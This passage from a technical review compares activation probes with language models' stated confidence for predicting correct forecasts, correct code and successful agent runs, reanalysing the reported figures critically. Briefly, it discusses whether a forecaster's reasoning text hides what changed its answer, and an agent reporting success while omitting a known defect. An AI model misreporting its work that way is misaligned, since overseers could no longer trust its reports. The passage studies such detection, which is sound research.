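To see why, they made a 32-billion-weight forecaster answer immediately by inserting an empty reasoning section after the prompt. On 67% of the test questions, its immediate answer matched the answer it gave most often after reasoning. Its average stated confidence on each question was also nearly the same with or without reasoning (rank correlation 0.90), and reasoning raised its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. The prompt mattered far more. In the 8-billion-weight version, accuracy was 86%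 to 94% when the articles mentioned the correct answer and about 30% when they did not.

The prompt mostly determines whether a model's forecast is correct, whereas success in mathematics depends much more on the steps the model works through. Agent runs are presumably closer to mathematics, because most of what determines their success happens after the agent has read the task.

Probes on finished answers also have a longer history. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) applied the idea to hallucinations, the false statements that models make up, and argued that a model's activations contain more information about these errors than its answers do. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, directly compared the points before and after the answer on nine sets of factual, logical and mathematical questions. Five open models stated their confidence at both points,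 and Kale trained a probe at each.

The confidence that the models stated before answering had an average AUROC of 0.56 to 0.61, depending on the subject, and the best probes scored 0.05 to 0.11 higher. After the models answered, the probes' lead was 0.07 to 0.15, so having an answer to assess did not close the gap. The probes worked best in the middle layers, and their calibration often got worse in later layers. This is a reason for caution about studies that use only the final layer, as Mammen and colleagues did with their coding agents.

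Probes do not always predict correctness better than confidence scores do. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a probe on activations just before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, compared with 0.62 for a calibrated confidence score. The same activations predicted the model's confidence fairly well, but they contained little information about whether its answer was right.

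### One study, four comparisons

Sarfati and colleagues tested probes against stated confidence on several models, and the results differ enough to be worth setting side by side.

| Model and task | Probe AUROC | Stated AUROC | Probe ECE | Stated ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, forecasts | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, forecasts | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
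| GLM-4.5-Air, forecasts | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |
| Qwen3-8B after calibration training, mathematics | 0.929 | at most 0.865 | 0.143 | 0.125 (recalibrated) |

On the 8-billion-parameter forecaster, the probe and the model's own probabilities ranked answers equally well, but the probe was better calibrated because the model was overconfident in the upper half of the scale. When the model gave a probability of about 0.93, it was right 70% of the time, and at about 0.75 it was right 44% of the time. Below 0.5, its probabilities were nearly accurate.

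Even the tie in ranking may slightly overstate the probe's performance, because Sarfati and colleagues seem to have picked the probe by its scores on the test questions. They had trained 756 probes, one for each combination of 36 layers, three ways of combining the tokens and seven points in the text. On news questions from another source, the probe was still better calibrated than the model (an ECE of 0.140 against 0.178), but both were much worse calibrated than on the original questions.

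The probe also ranked better for the two GLM models, which had no special training in forecasting. Its input was the prompt and the reasoning, cut off before the final answer, but the models often wrote a draft answer or a probability in the middle of their reasoning. A probe could therefore score well partly by picking up what the model had already written.

Sarfati and colleagues repeated the comparison without those runs. For GLM-4.7-Flash this left 423 usable runs out of 2,960, and the probe's lead shrank to 0.055, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.006 to 0.111. That interval includes zero, so the lead could be due to chance. For GLM-4.5-Air the lead was 0.110 on 1,747 runs, with an interval from 0.069 to 0.149.

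The mathematics test measures whether the gap remains after developers train a model to state its confidence accurately. Sarfati and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a recipe that rewards correct answers and accurate confidence separately, then tested it on 145 competition problems with four attempts each. The probe ranked best, 0.064 ahead of the probability of the model's own tokens, which came second with the 0.865 shown in the table. The stated confidence therefore scored no higher than 0.865. Before the training, the probe's lead was more than twice as large, with a score of 0.894 against 0.752 for the token probabilities.

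After the researchers rescaled the stated confidence using labelled examples, it was better calibrated than the probe, at 0.125 against 0.143. They report the difference as 0.040, which doesn't match those two figures. Training and rescaling together removed the probe's advantage in calibration and reduced its advantage on the other score.

### What the reasoning text discloses

Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether the forecaster's written reasoning shows what changed its forecast. For 354 questions, they removed one news article at a time from the prompt and compared the new forecast with the original. Of 1,303 removals, 460 changed the stated probability by more than 0.05. In 107 of those (23%), the reasoning text changed no more than it does between repeated runs on the same prompt.

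The 23% is a rough figure. The researchers averaged only three runs per prompt, so some shifts of 0.05 may be due to chance, in which case there was no real effect to mention in the reasoning. They measured changes in the text by the overlap of words and characters, which could miss a short but important change and could count rewording as a real one.

The result was different when the researchers inserted one fabricated article into the prompts for 489 questions. The model adopted the false evidence and cited it in 81.2% of them, and adopted it without mentioning it in only 2.5%.

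The probe's output moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 83.6% of all cases, and in 78.5% of the 107 cases where the reasoning had not changed. Sarfati and colleagues therefore describe the probe as a lie detector, which seems too strong. In those 107 cases the stated probability had also moved, so the model's output showed the change in its forecast but not the cause. The probe does not identify the cause either, since its output is a single score that is not tied to any article.

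### What a fair comparison needs

A probe learns from labelled outcomes, often thousands of them, and this training moves its scores closer to the model's actual success rate. Researchers usually use the model's stated confidence without adjusting it against labels. The probe may therefore have a lower expected calibration error (ECE) only because it had access to labels.

Rescaling a model's stated confidence can also greatly reduce its calibration error. In *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), Platt scaling fitted on half of the data cut the ECE of one small model's stated confidence on trivia from 0.568 to 0.008 on the other half. But rescaling can also make signals that carry hardly any information look well calibrated. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) tested four rescaling methods on a range of confidence scores. With a random split of the data, all four brought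 the ECE of almost every score close to zero, including the least informative ones, so AUROC is needed to tell the scores apart.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, sampled 100 answers to each test question to estimate how often a model gets it right. They then predicted that rate from the question alone, once with a probe and once by asking the model. They fitted the probe and the rescaling of the model's stated number on the same training questions, with the same labels. Here are the Brier scores for two of their seven question sets.

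| Model | Questions | Stated, raw | Stated, rescaled | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | TriviaQA | 0.272 | 0.184 | 0.110 |
| Olmo-3-7B | AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.213 | 0.154 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.246 | 0.166 | 0.116 |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME | 0.409 | 0.133 | 0.058 |
| gpt-oss-20b | TriviaQA | 0.120 | 0.081 | 0.103 |
| gpt-oss-20b | AIME | 0.058 | 0.055 | 0.097 |

Rescaling the stated confidence narrowed its gap with the probe for the two smaller models, but the probe still did better on all seven sets for Olmo-3-7B and on five of seven for Qwen3-8B. For gpt-oss-20b, the probe never did better than the rescaled confidence and tied with it once. This model's stated confidence also ranked the questions better than the probe did on six of the seven sets.

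Comparing a probe with raw stated confidence can be misleading, as one Qwen3-8B result shows. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions that the model gets right 3% of the time, its raw stated confidence had an ECE of 0.549, compared with 0.040 for the probe. After rescaling, the stated confidence had an ECE of 0.021, lower than the probe's. Yet neither signal could rank the questions (both had rank correlations of about 0.03), so their low ECEs reflected only that the model nearly always fails.

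Yang and colleagues' comparison is still uneven, this time in favour of the model's stated confidence. Their prompt asked the model to reason about its uncertainty before giving a number, and gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model, so it may have worked on the question first. The probe used only the question. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that a question-only probe predicts less well on this model as its reasoning effort rises. A fair test would probe the activations when the model states its number, so that the probe and the number reflect the same reasoning.

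*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most benchmarks use a single prompt, although stated confidence also depends on how the prompt is worded. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, for example, the bug-hunting prompt lowered coding agents' estimates. Researchers who choose the best of many layers for the probe should also choose the best of several prompts for stated confidence, and make both choices on data kept out of the final test.

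A probe's performance also depends on whether the test questions resemble the training questions. Yang and colleagues trained a probe for gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, where the model nearly always fails, and applied it to GSM8K, where the model is right 96% of the time. The probe's Brier score was 0.85, far worse than the 0.32 for random guessing, while the model's raw stated confidence scored 0.025. Probes carried over better between question sets in the same subject.

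Rescaling a model's stated confidence can fail in the same way. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, fitted a correction on clear photographs and applied it to very dark ones, where the model's accuracy fell to 22%. The ECE rose from 0.650 to 0.756. Agents often meet tasks unlike those in any training set, so a comparison that is meant to apply to agents should test both signals on unfamiliar tasks.

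These probing results come from open models, several of which have stated confidence that poorly predicts whether they are correct. For closed models, outsiders can measure only stated confidence. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet and Gemini to judge material such as agents' action plans and possibly deceptive conversations. The models' stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.68, respectively. The tasks differ from the trivia and mathematics above, but a probe on these models would probably have to beat a higher AUROC than the 0.50 to 0.60 for many small models' stated confidence.

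## Predicting bugs in code the model wrote

Code is a convenient source of labels for probes because each task in a coding benchmark comes with unit tests, which run the submitted program on known inputs and compare its results with the expected ones. Researchers label a program correct if it passes every test and incorrect otherwise.

As with agent runs, the labels are only as reliable as the tests. HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, has about eight tests per problem. BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 harder tasks that use outside software libraries, has between five and six per task.

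When a model writes ten programs for the same task, a signal that ranks the right ones above the wrong ones can't just be measuring how hard the task is. Not every study in this area makes this comparison, and results are much weaker in those that do.

### From pairs of programs to a score

Ribeiro and Devanbu (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, adapted a method other researchers had used to find a direction for truthfulness. One of their examples is a HumanEval task that asks for the sum of the odd elements at even positions in a list, counting from 0. A model-written program loops over the odd positions instead. For the list [5, 8, 7, 1], the right answer is 5 + 7 = 12, but the program returns 1.

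CodeLlama-7B, a small open coding model, gave this wrong program a higher probability than a correct one. Asking the model how confident it was in each program did not put the correct one first either. Ribeiro and Devanbu's method did. It works as follows:

1. For each task, take the benchmark's reference solution and a program that fails the tests. Put each in a prompt with the task description, without any hint about which is correct.
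2. Run the model on both prompts without letting it write anything, and save the activation at the last token in every layer.
3. In each layer, subtract one activation in the pair from the other, which gives one difference vector per task.
4. Centre the difference vectors by subtracting their average from each of them.
5. Find their first principal component, which is the direction along which they vary most. If the vectors form a long, thin cloud of points, it runs along the length of the cloud.
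6. Fix the sign. A principal component has no front or back, so project the original activations onto it and flip it if most of the correct programs score low.
7. Choose the layer whose direction most often ranks the correct program above the wrong one on a separate set of validation tasks.
8. To score a new program, put it in a prompt that asks the model to consider the "amount of correctness" in the code. The score is the projection of the last token's activation onto the direction.

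The score has no natural threshold, so it can rank several programs for a task but can't classify a single one as right or wrong. Ribeiro and Devanbu found a direction using only 15 HumanEval tasks or 46 BigCodeBench tasks, and the calculation took a few seconds.

### Comparison with probability and stated confidence

Their main test gave the model four programs for a task, of which only the reference solution was correct, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. They compared the direction with three other ways to choose: the average log-probability of the program's tokens, the model's rating of the code on a seven-step scale from "Very low" to "Very high", and the probability that the model answered "True" when asked whether the code was correct.

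| Correct program chosen from four | Token probability | Confidence rating | True/false question | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench, Mistral-7B | 5.7% | 28.9% | 23.7% | 51.1% |
| BigCodeBench, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 5.0% | 38.0% | 41.1% | 54.4% |
| BigCodeBench, CodeLlama-7B | 4.8% | 24.7% | 23.7% | 50.3% |
| BigCodeBench, OpenCoder-8B | 6.4% | 24.5% | 27.3% | 56.3% |
| HumanEval, Mistral-7B | 21.3% | 40.6% | 15.3% | 49.3% |
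| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 36.8% | 7.0% | 6.7% | 60.7% |
| HumanEval, CodeLlama-7B | 21.3% | 28.9% | 26.5% | 41.4% |
| HumanEval, OpenCoder-8B | 36.5% | 31.0% | 9.9% | 44.0% |

The direction was best in every row, by 7.5 to 29 percentage points. But on BigCodeBench, selecting programs by token probability found the correct one about 5% of the time, far less often than guessing would, which suggests a problem with the test. A likely reason is that other language models (Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash) wrote all the wrong programs, while the correct one always came from the benchmark. Language models tend to give high probability to text that resembles their own.

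The direction's scores could also reflect this shortcut, because the direction came from the same kind of pairs, a reference solution and a model's failed attempt. A direction that only distinguished benchmark code from model-written code would do well on this test without any information about bugs. The models were also rating programs they had not written, so neither their ratings nor the direction's scores measure self-knowledge.

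### Ranking a model's own attempts

Ribeiro and Devanbu's second test rules out the shortcut. They had each model write ten programs per task and used the direction to rank the programs. The table shows the share of tasks where the top-ranked program passed the tests. The last column is for a direction derived from a few simple tasks that another model invented.

| Top-ranked program passes | Random pick | Token probability | Confidence rating | Direction (same benchmark) | Direction (invented tasks) |
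|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Mistral-7B | 38.0% | 33.9% | 26.4% | 41.3% | 41.3% |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 64.5% | 80.2% | 24.8% | 85.1% | 85.1% |
| HumanEval, CodeLlama-7B | 35.5% | 39.7% | 31.4% | 35.5% | 31.4% |
| HumanEval, OpenCoder-8B | 76.9% | 76.0% | 64.5% | 63.6% | 80.2% |
| BigCodeBench, Mistral-7B | 3.5% | 3.0% | 3.5% | 1.4% | 5.7% |
| BigCodeBench, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 5.7% | 5.2% | 3.0% | 4.9% | 5.2% |
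| BigCodeBench, CodeLlama-7B | 1.6% | 2.7% | 2.5% | 0.8% | 2.7% |
| BigCodeBench, OpenCoder-8B | 7.6% | 6.8% | 6.8% | 6.8% | 8.4% |

On BigCodeBench, the direction derived from the same benchmark did worse than a random pick for all four models, although the same procedure had found the correct program more than half the time in the first test. One would expect this if the direction mostly detected reference solutions. The evidence is weak, though, because three much larger models had all failed these tasks, and 1.4% of 367 tasks is only five.

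Ranking improved some results on HumanEval, most of all for Qwen, which scored 85.1% against 64.5% for a random pick. But Qwen also scored 85.1% with a single attempt at a low temperature, which keeps a model close to its most probable tokens, so ranking ten attempts sampled with more variety only matched that score. On BigCodeBench, even the best direction left Qwen and OpenCoder below their single-attempt scores of 7.4% and 11.4%.

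Ribeiro and Devanbu report larger gains when a task counts as solved if any of the top few programs works. On BigCodeBench, their best ranking method then improved on a single attempt by an average of 51.1%. Random ranking also improved on a single attempt, by 32.5%, so much of the gain comes from having several programs to try. Few of the differences between ranking methods were statistically significant.

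Every model's stated ratings of its own code did worse than a random pick on HumanEval. The direction usually did better than the stated ratings, but those ratings are a weak baseline for these small models.

### Principal component or mean difference

In a follow-up, *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) tested how much the results depend on the method. Accuracy in the first study ranged from 41% to 63% when choosing from four programs, and varied a good deal with the tasks used to find the direction.

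Either the principal component or the mean difference can be used to turn the pairs into a direction. The mean difference, the simpler method described earlier, subtracts one group's average activation from the other's. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, the first tracking correctness and the second the program's length. In four pairs, the correct program's activation minus the incorrect one's is (2, 5), (2, −5), (2, 4) and (2, −4). The mean difference is (2, 0), which points only along correctness because the differences in length cancel out. The principal component points along program length because the pairs' differences vary most there.

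Now suppose the correct program is always the shorter one and the differences are (2, −5), (2, −5), (2, −4) and (2, −4). The mean difference becomes (2, −4.5), so the score depends more on length than on correctness. The mean difference still captures correctness but mixes in anything that regularly accompanies it, whereas the principal component can miss correctness altogether if something else varies more. Centring can also hurt the principal component because, if researchers always subtract in the same order, it removes the mean difference between correct and incorrect programs.

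Ribeiro and colleagues tested 576 configurations, covering every combination of the two methods, two places to read the activation (the last token, or an average over the program's tokens), three prompt wordings for finding the direction, two for testing it, three sources of training pairs, two benchmarks and four models. Accuracy ranged from about 10% to 79%, and no configuration was best everywhere. The mean difference was the only choice that was generally better on both benchmarks.

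The best place to read the activation depended on the benchmark. With the mean difference and a neutral prompt, averaging over the program's tokens gave 71% to 77% on BigCodeBench, compared with 48% to 54% for the last token. On HumanEval the last token was better, with 65% to 75% against 50% to 64%. Average accuracy on BigCodeBench also depended on the source of the pairs. It was 52% with pairs from the same benchmark, 35% with pairs from MBPP+ (a set of beginner problems), and 22% with the invented tasks, which is no better than guessing.

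Prompt formatting also seems to affect the scores. Ribeiro and colleagues reproduced the first study's figures with plain-text prompts, but when they switched to each model's chat format, the same method scored about 40% to 43% on BigCodeBench, down from 50% to 56%.

### Pairs that differ only in the bug

Besides the bug, the two programs for the odd-elements task have different variable names, and one uses a loop where the other uses a single line. Ribeiro and colleagues expected that removing such differences would give a cleaner direction. They copied reference solutions and made one small edit to each copy, such as changing `==` to `!=` or deleting a statement. They kept the copies that then failed the tests, which left 27,928 broken programs for BigCodeBench and 4,566 for HumanEval.

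A direction from these pairs distinguished a new solution from its own broken copy 83.3% of the time on BigCodeBench and 71.6% on HumanEval, where chance is 50%. But when it was used to choose among four independent programs on BigCodeBench, it was right only 19.6% of the time, while directions from ordinary pairs averaged 56.7%. On HumanEval the gap was much smaller, with 47.6% for these pairs and 52.8% for ordinary ones. Part of the failure on BigCodeBench came from choosing the wrong layer, but choosing the layer on the benchmark's own tasks raised accuracy only to 32.9%.

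Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that telling a program from a damaged copy of itself differs from judging an independent attempt. The result also fits the suspicion that the ordinary directions partly detect reference solutions, since a broken copy keeps the original's style and gives no clue about who wrote it. They also had a larger model rewrite the broken programs without fixing the bugs, which should have restored some of a model's style. Accuracy on BigCodeBench stayed at 19.0%, which counts against this explanation, but the rewrites still derived from the reference solutions, so the question remains open.

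### Classifiers trained on thousands of programs

In *Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary classifier on much more data. Their classifier, OPENIA, is a small neural network that takes as input the final-layer activation of the last token the model wrote. Five open coding models, with 1.3 to 13 billion weights, each wrote ten programs per task. The table shows OPENIA's accuracy on HumanEval after training on MBPP, a set of 500 simpler problems. I have added the accuracy of always predicting each model's more common label.

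| Code written by | Same label for every program | Model judging its own code | o4-mini as judge | OPENIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Magicoder-7B | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.56 |

OPENIA was more accurate than the models' judgements of their own code in every row. But the last three models' self-judgements were exactly as accurate as giving every program the same verdict. CodeLlama-13B's accuracy of 0.41, for example, is the share of its programs that were correct, so calling every program correct would score the same. Outperforming these self-judgements is therefore weak evidence that a model has internal information about correctness that it doesn't report. For two of the five models, giving every program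 the more common label would also have been more accurate than OPENIA.

OpenAI's o4-mini, given only the text, did far better than any of them. HumanEval has been public since 2021, so o4-mini may have been trained on its solutions. Its lead disappeared on DevEval, a set of 1,825 tasks from real code repositories, where the judge cannot see the rest of the project. Accuracy there was 0.70 to 0.87 for o4-mini and 0.75 to 0.86 for OPENIA. These figures are hard to interpret because 75% to 88% of the programs were wrong, so rejecting every program would have been about as accurate. On F1-score, where rejecting everything is less likely to score well, OPENIA scored 0.73 to 0.83, compared with 0.69 to 0.83 for a classifier that used only the code's text.

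OPENIA is also sensitive to the wording of the prompt. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, its F1-score was 0.79 when the training and test tasks used the same prompt template and 0.67 when they used different ones. Bui and colleagues used OPENIA to pick the best of several attempts, which raised the share of solved tasks by an average of about 7%, for example from 63% to 67%.

*Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection* (Vu, Bui and colleagues, 2025) introduces a successor, AutoProbe, that learns which activations to use. AutoProbe takes activations from evenly spaced layers at the first and last tokens of the answer and of the code. It gives each activation h a score w · h + b, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The classifier then works on a combination of the weighted activations. Training adjusts w and b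 along with the classifier, so each model gets its own selection.

On standalone problems, AutoProbe was more accurate than OPENIA for four of six models, at 0.63 to 0.71 against 0.56 to 0.69, but o4-mini scored far higher, at 0.91 to 0.97. AutoProbe did best at predicting whether two automatic security scanners would flag a program, scoring 0.82 to 0.91 against o4-mini's 0.50 to 0.69. Classifiers that used only the code's text scored 0.75 to 0.86, so much of what the scanners look for is visible in the code.

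### Before the first line of code

Lugoloobi and colleagues had already predicted success on code problems before the model wrote anything. Di Cicco (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, using Qwen3-4B and 444 programming problems, ranging from easy to hard, from LiveCodeBench. The model's first attempt passed the tests on 178 of them. A linear probe on the activation at the last prompt token predicted which ones with an AUROC of 0.881, averaged over 50 random splits of the problems. Di Cicco chose the layer using only the training problems in each split.

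The length of the prompt alone predicted success with an AUROC of 0.657, so the probe might owe part of its score to measuring length. To remove this effect, Di Cicco fitted a straight line for each of the activation's 2,560 numbers, predicting it from the prompt's length in tokens, n, and kept only what the line did not explain:

r = h − (a + b · n)

Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.01 for one of these numbers. For a prompt of 300 tokens, the line predicts 1 + 0.01 × 300 = 4, so an observed value of 4.5 becomes 4.5 − 4 = 0.5. A probe trained on these remainders still had an AUROC of 0.842.

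This removes only the linear effect of length. However, three models more flexible than a linear one scored no higher than 0.657 using length alone, so probably little of length's effect remained. Task difficulty is a bigger concern, because Di Cicco did not control for it. Like Lugoloobi and colleagues, Di Cicco did not collect the model's stated confidence.

A second experiment also points to task difficulty. Di Cicco gave the model its failed program and the error message and let it try again, up to four times. The model fixed only 20 of the 266 failures. Most of the failed tasks were probably too hard for this model, and one can predict that kind of failure from the task alone.

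### A particular bug or a likely failure

Di Cicco's probe makes its prediction before the model writes the program, so it can only detect that failure is likely. A probe on a finished program could in principle detect the bug itself, but a correct prediction doesn't show that it did. Bui and colleagues acknowledge that OPENIA doesn't identify the type or location of an error.

An example from Vu and colleagues suggests that OPENIA may not be responding to the bug in a program. Three models were asked for a function that checks whether a number is the difference of two squares. All three wrote nearly the same wrong program, which checks for the sum of two squares. OPENIA labelled CodeLlama's program incorrect but the other two correct. Vu and colleagues attribute this to the last token, which was "correctly" in CodeLlama's answer and "False" in the others. Each model had its own classifier,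 so the labels could have differed anyway, but classifiers that detected the shared mistake should have labelled all three programs incorrect.

The broken copies of reference solutions are better evidence that activations respond to individual bugs, since the edit was the only difference within each pair. But some edits, such as replacing a condition with `True`, also make the code look odd, so the direction might partly measure how unusual the code is.

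In *Where's the Bug?*, Stein, Wayne and colleagues (2025) trained the Bug Attention Probe to find the faulty line in a piece of code. Its training labels indicated only whether the code contained a bug, not where. The probe learns to weight each token by how useful it is for that judgement. Each line's score is the sum of its tokens' weights, and the highest-scoring line is the guess.

Across eight collections of bugs, the line that the probe ranked highest using Llama-3.2-11B's activations was faulty 35.0% of the time, compared with 8.7% for a random line and 18.1% for GPT-4o when asked directly. The probe's results ranged from about 10% to 58%, and some of the collections consist of syntax errors, which are easier to spot than logic errors. On real Java bugs from a newer release of one collection, the probe found a faulty line 24.6% of the time, compared with 16.6% for a random line. On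 code of 60 lines or more, it did hardly better than chance. This is a serious limit for coding agents, whose changes often span several files.

The bugs in this study came from existing collections, not from the probed model's own output. The results therefore show that a model's activations contain some information about where a bug is when the model reads someone else's code, but don't show that they did when the model wrote a bug itself. Rozanov (2026), in *Multi-task LLMs for Bug Classification*, classifies each line of whole files, but trains a language model specifically to find bugs, so this also doesn't test what a model computes while writing code. Ribeiro and Devanbu mention work by Huang and colleagues that comes closer, using internal states to flag risky lines when a model repairs, translates or edits code.

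A direct test would be to record a model's activations while it writes a program, use the program's tests and a minimal fix to find the faulty line, and check whether the signal changes at that line or was already low when the model finished reading the task. If the signal changes at the faulty line, an agent that reported success would have left out a specific defect, whereas if it was already low, the agent would have left out only that it often fails such tasks.

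## Predicting whether a whole agent task succeeds

A function that a model writes in one go gets one label, and so does an agent's whole run, which may take dozens of steps. A probe trained on agent runs therefore has many more activations to learn from than a probe trained on single answers, but far fewer labels.

### One label for many steps

A single step in an agent's run often can't be labeled right or wrong the way a single answer usually can. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, points out that long tasks have many valid solutions, so several actions may be reasonable at each step, and only the final outcome gives a clear label. For example, an agent that has to put a clean mug in a cabinet can look for the mug first on the desk or in the sink and succeed either way.

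The environment also gives the agent feedback. If a command contains a typo, the agent sees an error message and can fix the command at the next step, so an early mistake is only weak evidence that the run will fail. The feedback also adds evidence about success to the text, making it available to the agent, a probe or anyone reading the text.

Researchers often label every step of a run with the run's outcome. This yields many labelled activations, but 50 steps from one run all share one label. Hathidara describes three reasons a confidence score might then rank steps correctly: the task is easy, the attempt is going well, or the run is near its end.

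A step's position in a run can be a strong predictor of whether the run succeeds. When Hathidara tested Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, about 20% of runs succeeded, but only 5.7% of all steps came from successful runs. Failed runs must have been about four times as long on average, so a score that only counts steps would do well. On recorded runs from ALFWorld, TextWorld (text adventure games) and WebShop (a simulated online shop), a predictor that used only the step number and output length had AUROCs of 0.787, 0.855 and 0.799, compared with 0.517, 0.578 and 0.462 for the agent's stated confidence.

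Run length can also leak into a test. Some studies score a predictor after the first 25% of a run, but that point is known only once the run has ended. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* reports that a published failure predictor had an AUROC of 0.630 at the 25% mark, compared with 0.566 at a fixed cut-off with a similar number of turns. The final length of the run alone had an AUROC of 0.614.

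### Two scores for a finished run

Mammen and colleagues avoid labelling steps by reducing each run to a single score. They ran three coding models on InterCode, a collection of interactive tasks made up of 200 Bash command-line tasks, 1,014 SQL database queries and 971 Python problems. Each model attempted each task once, in at most ten turns.

Their first method, Latent Trajectory Dynamics, summarises how the activations move during the run. It takes the activation at the end of the task description, of each piece of reasoning, of each action and of each piece of feedback. For two neighbouring activations, it computes the cosine displacement

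d = 1 − (h(t) · h(t+1)) / (‖h(t)‖ ‖h(t+1)‖)

where ‖h‖ is the length of the vector h. The result is 0 when the two vectors point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite. A move from (3, 4) to (4, 3) gives 1 − 24/25 = 0.04, while a move from (3, 4) to (−4, 3) gives 1.

Cosine displacement ignores changes in a vector's length, so the method also measures the distance between the two activations divided by the length of the first. It also computes path efficiency, which is the distance between the run's first and last activations divided by the total distance travelled. A run that goes from (0, 0) to (3, 0) to (3, 4) ends 5 units from its start after travelling 7, so its efficiency is 0.71. An agent that goes round in circles should have a low efficiency. Averages, trends and similar summaries of these quantities give 28 numbers per run, which describe how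 far the activations moved but not what they contained. A logistic regression predicts success from these numbers.

The second method, the Action Representation Probe, keeps the content by applying a linear probe to the averaged final-layer activations from the end of each action. Mammen and colleagues leave out the submit action so that the probe can't learn from the wording of a submission.

They compared both methods with two baselines that use only token probabilities. The simpler baseline is the average probability of the tokens the agent wrote. The stronger one, Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), uses 48 features that describe how those probabilities develop over the run. All four methods used the same training and test splits.

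| AUROC | Runs that succeed | Token probability | HTC | Movement summary | Action probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Bash | 33.5% | 0.627 | 0.743 | 0.761 | 0.814 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, SQL | 71.3% | 0.624 | 0.743 | 0.771 | 0.842 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Python | 51.0% | 0.555 | 0.655 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Bash | 30.3% | 0.510 | 0.575 | 0.629 | 0.704 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, SQL | 67.4% | 0.702 | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.837 |
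| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Python | 47.3% | 0.509 | 0.684 | 0.659 | 0.718 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, Bash | 22.5% | 0.482 | 0.698 | 0.727 | 0.650 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, SQL | 50.0% | 0.454 | 0.726 | 0.624 | 0.788 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, Python | 35.6% | 0.520 | 0.645 | 0.670 | 0.784 |

The action probe beat HTC in eight of the nine settings, with an average lead of 0.06 over all nine. The movement summary did worse than HTC in four settings. One of these two internal methods was best in every setting, as Mammen and colleagues stress, but it was not always the same one, and a user would have to choose in advance.

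The action probe did worse only on DeepSeek's Bash runs, and that difference may be due to chance. Only 45 of those 200 runs succeeded, so an AUROC of about 0.65 has a standard error of roughly 0.05. The paper gives no confidence intervals for the scores.

The internal methods had no such lead in calibration. A baseline had the lowest expected calibration error in six of the nine settings, and in four of those six it was the average token probability, despite its poor ranking.

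### Compared with predicting the average

Because the Brier score depends on how often the agent succeeds, it needs a reference point. Suppose a share p of runs succeeds and a forecaster gives every run the probability p. The squared error is (1 − p)² on the successes and p² on the failures, so the average is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Qwen2.5-Coder-14B succeeded on 33.5% of Bash tasks, so always predicting a 33.5% chance of success gives a reference error of 0.335 × 0.665 = 0.223. The action probe's error was 0.162, so its skill, the share of the reference error that it removes, is 1 − 0.162/0.223, or about 27%.

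DeepSeek succeeded on 22.5% of the same tasks, so always predicting 0.225 gives a Brier score of 0.174. The action probe scored 0.167, a skill of 4%. Although that is close to the other probe's score of 0.162, the action probe hardly improves on a constant prediction, while the other probe is a useful predictor.

Across the nine settings, the action probe's skill ranges from 4% to 31%, with a median of 22%. HTC's skill ranges from about −5% to 25%. The negative value comes from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on Bash, where HTC did worse than always predicting the average. The action probe therefore provides some information about the outcome of a run, but most of the uncertainty remains.

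These results are little evidence of whether activations predict success better than the agents' stated confidence, because Mammen and colleagues never asked the agents how confident they were. The only baselines described in their appendix are two that use token probabilities. Hathidara found that Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence predicted success at close to chance level, which suggests that stated confidence would have been easy to beat for models of this size. In Hathidara's recordings, even the average uncertainty of the model's next-token predictions was a better predictor of success than its stated confidence.

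The scores also describe finished runs, since the action probe averages over all actions in a run. Mammen and colleagues estimate that the probe would take under 0.05 milliseconds per action and propose using it to stop failing agents early, but they don't report how well it works on unfinished runs. And because each model attempted each task only once, we can't tell from the data whether a model failed because that particular run went wrong or because the task was too hard.

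### Labelling steps before the run ends

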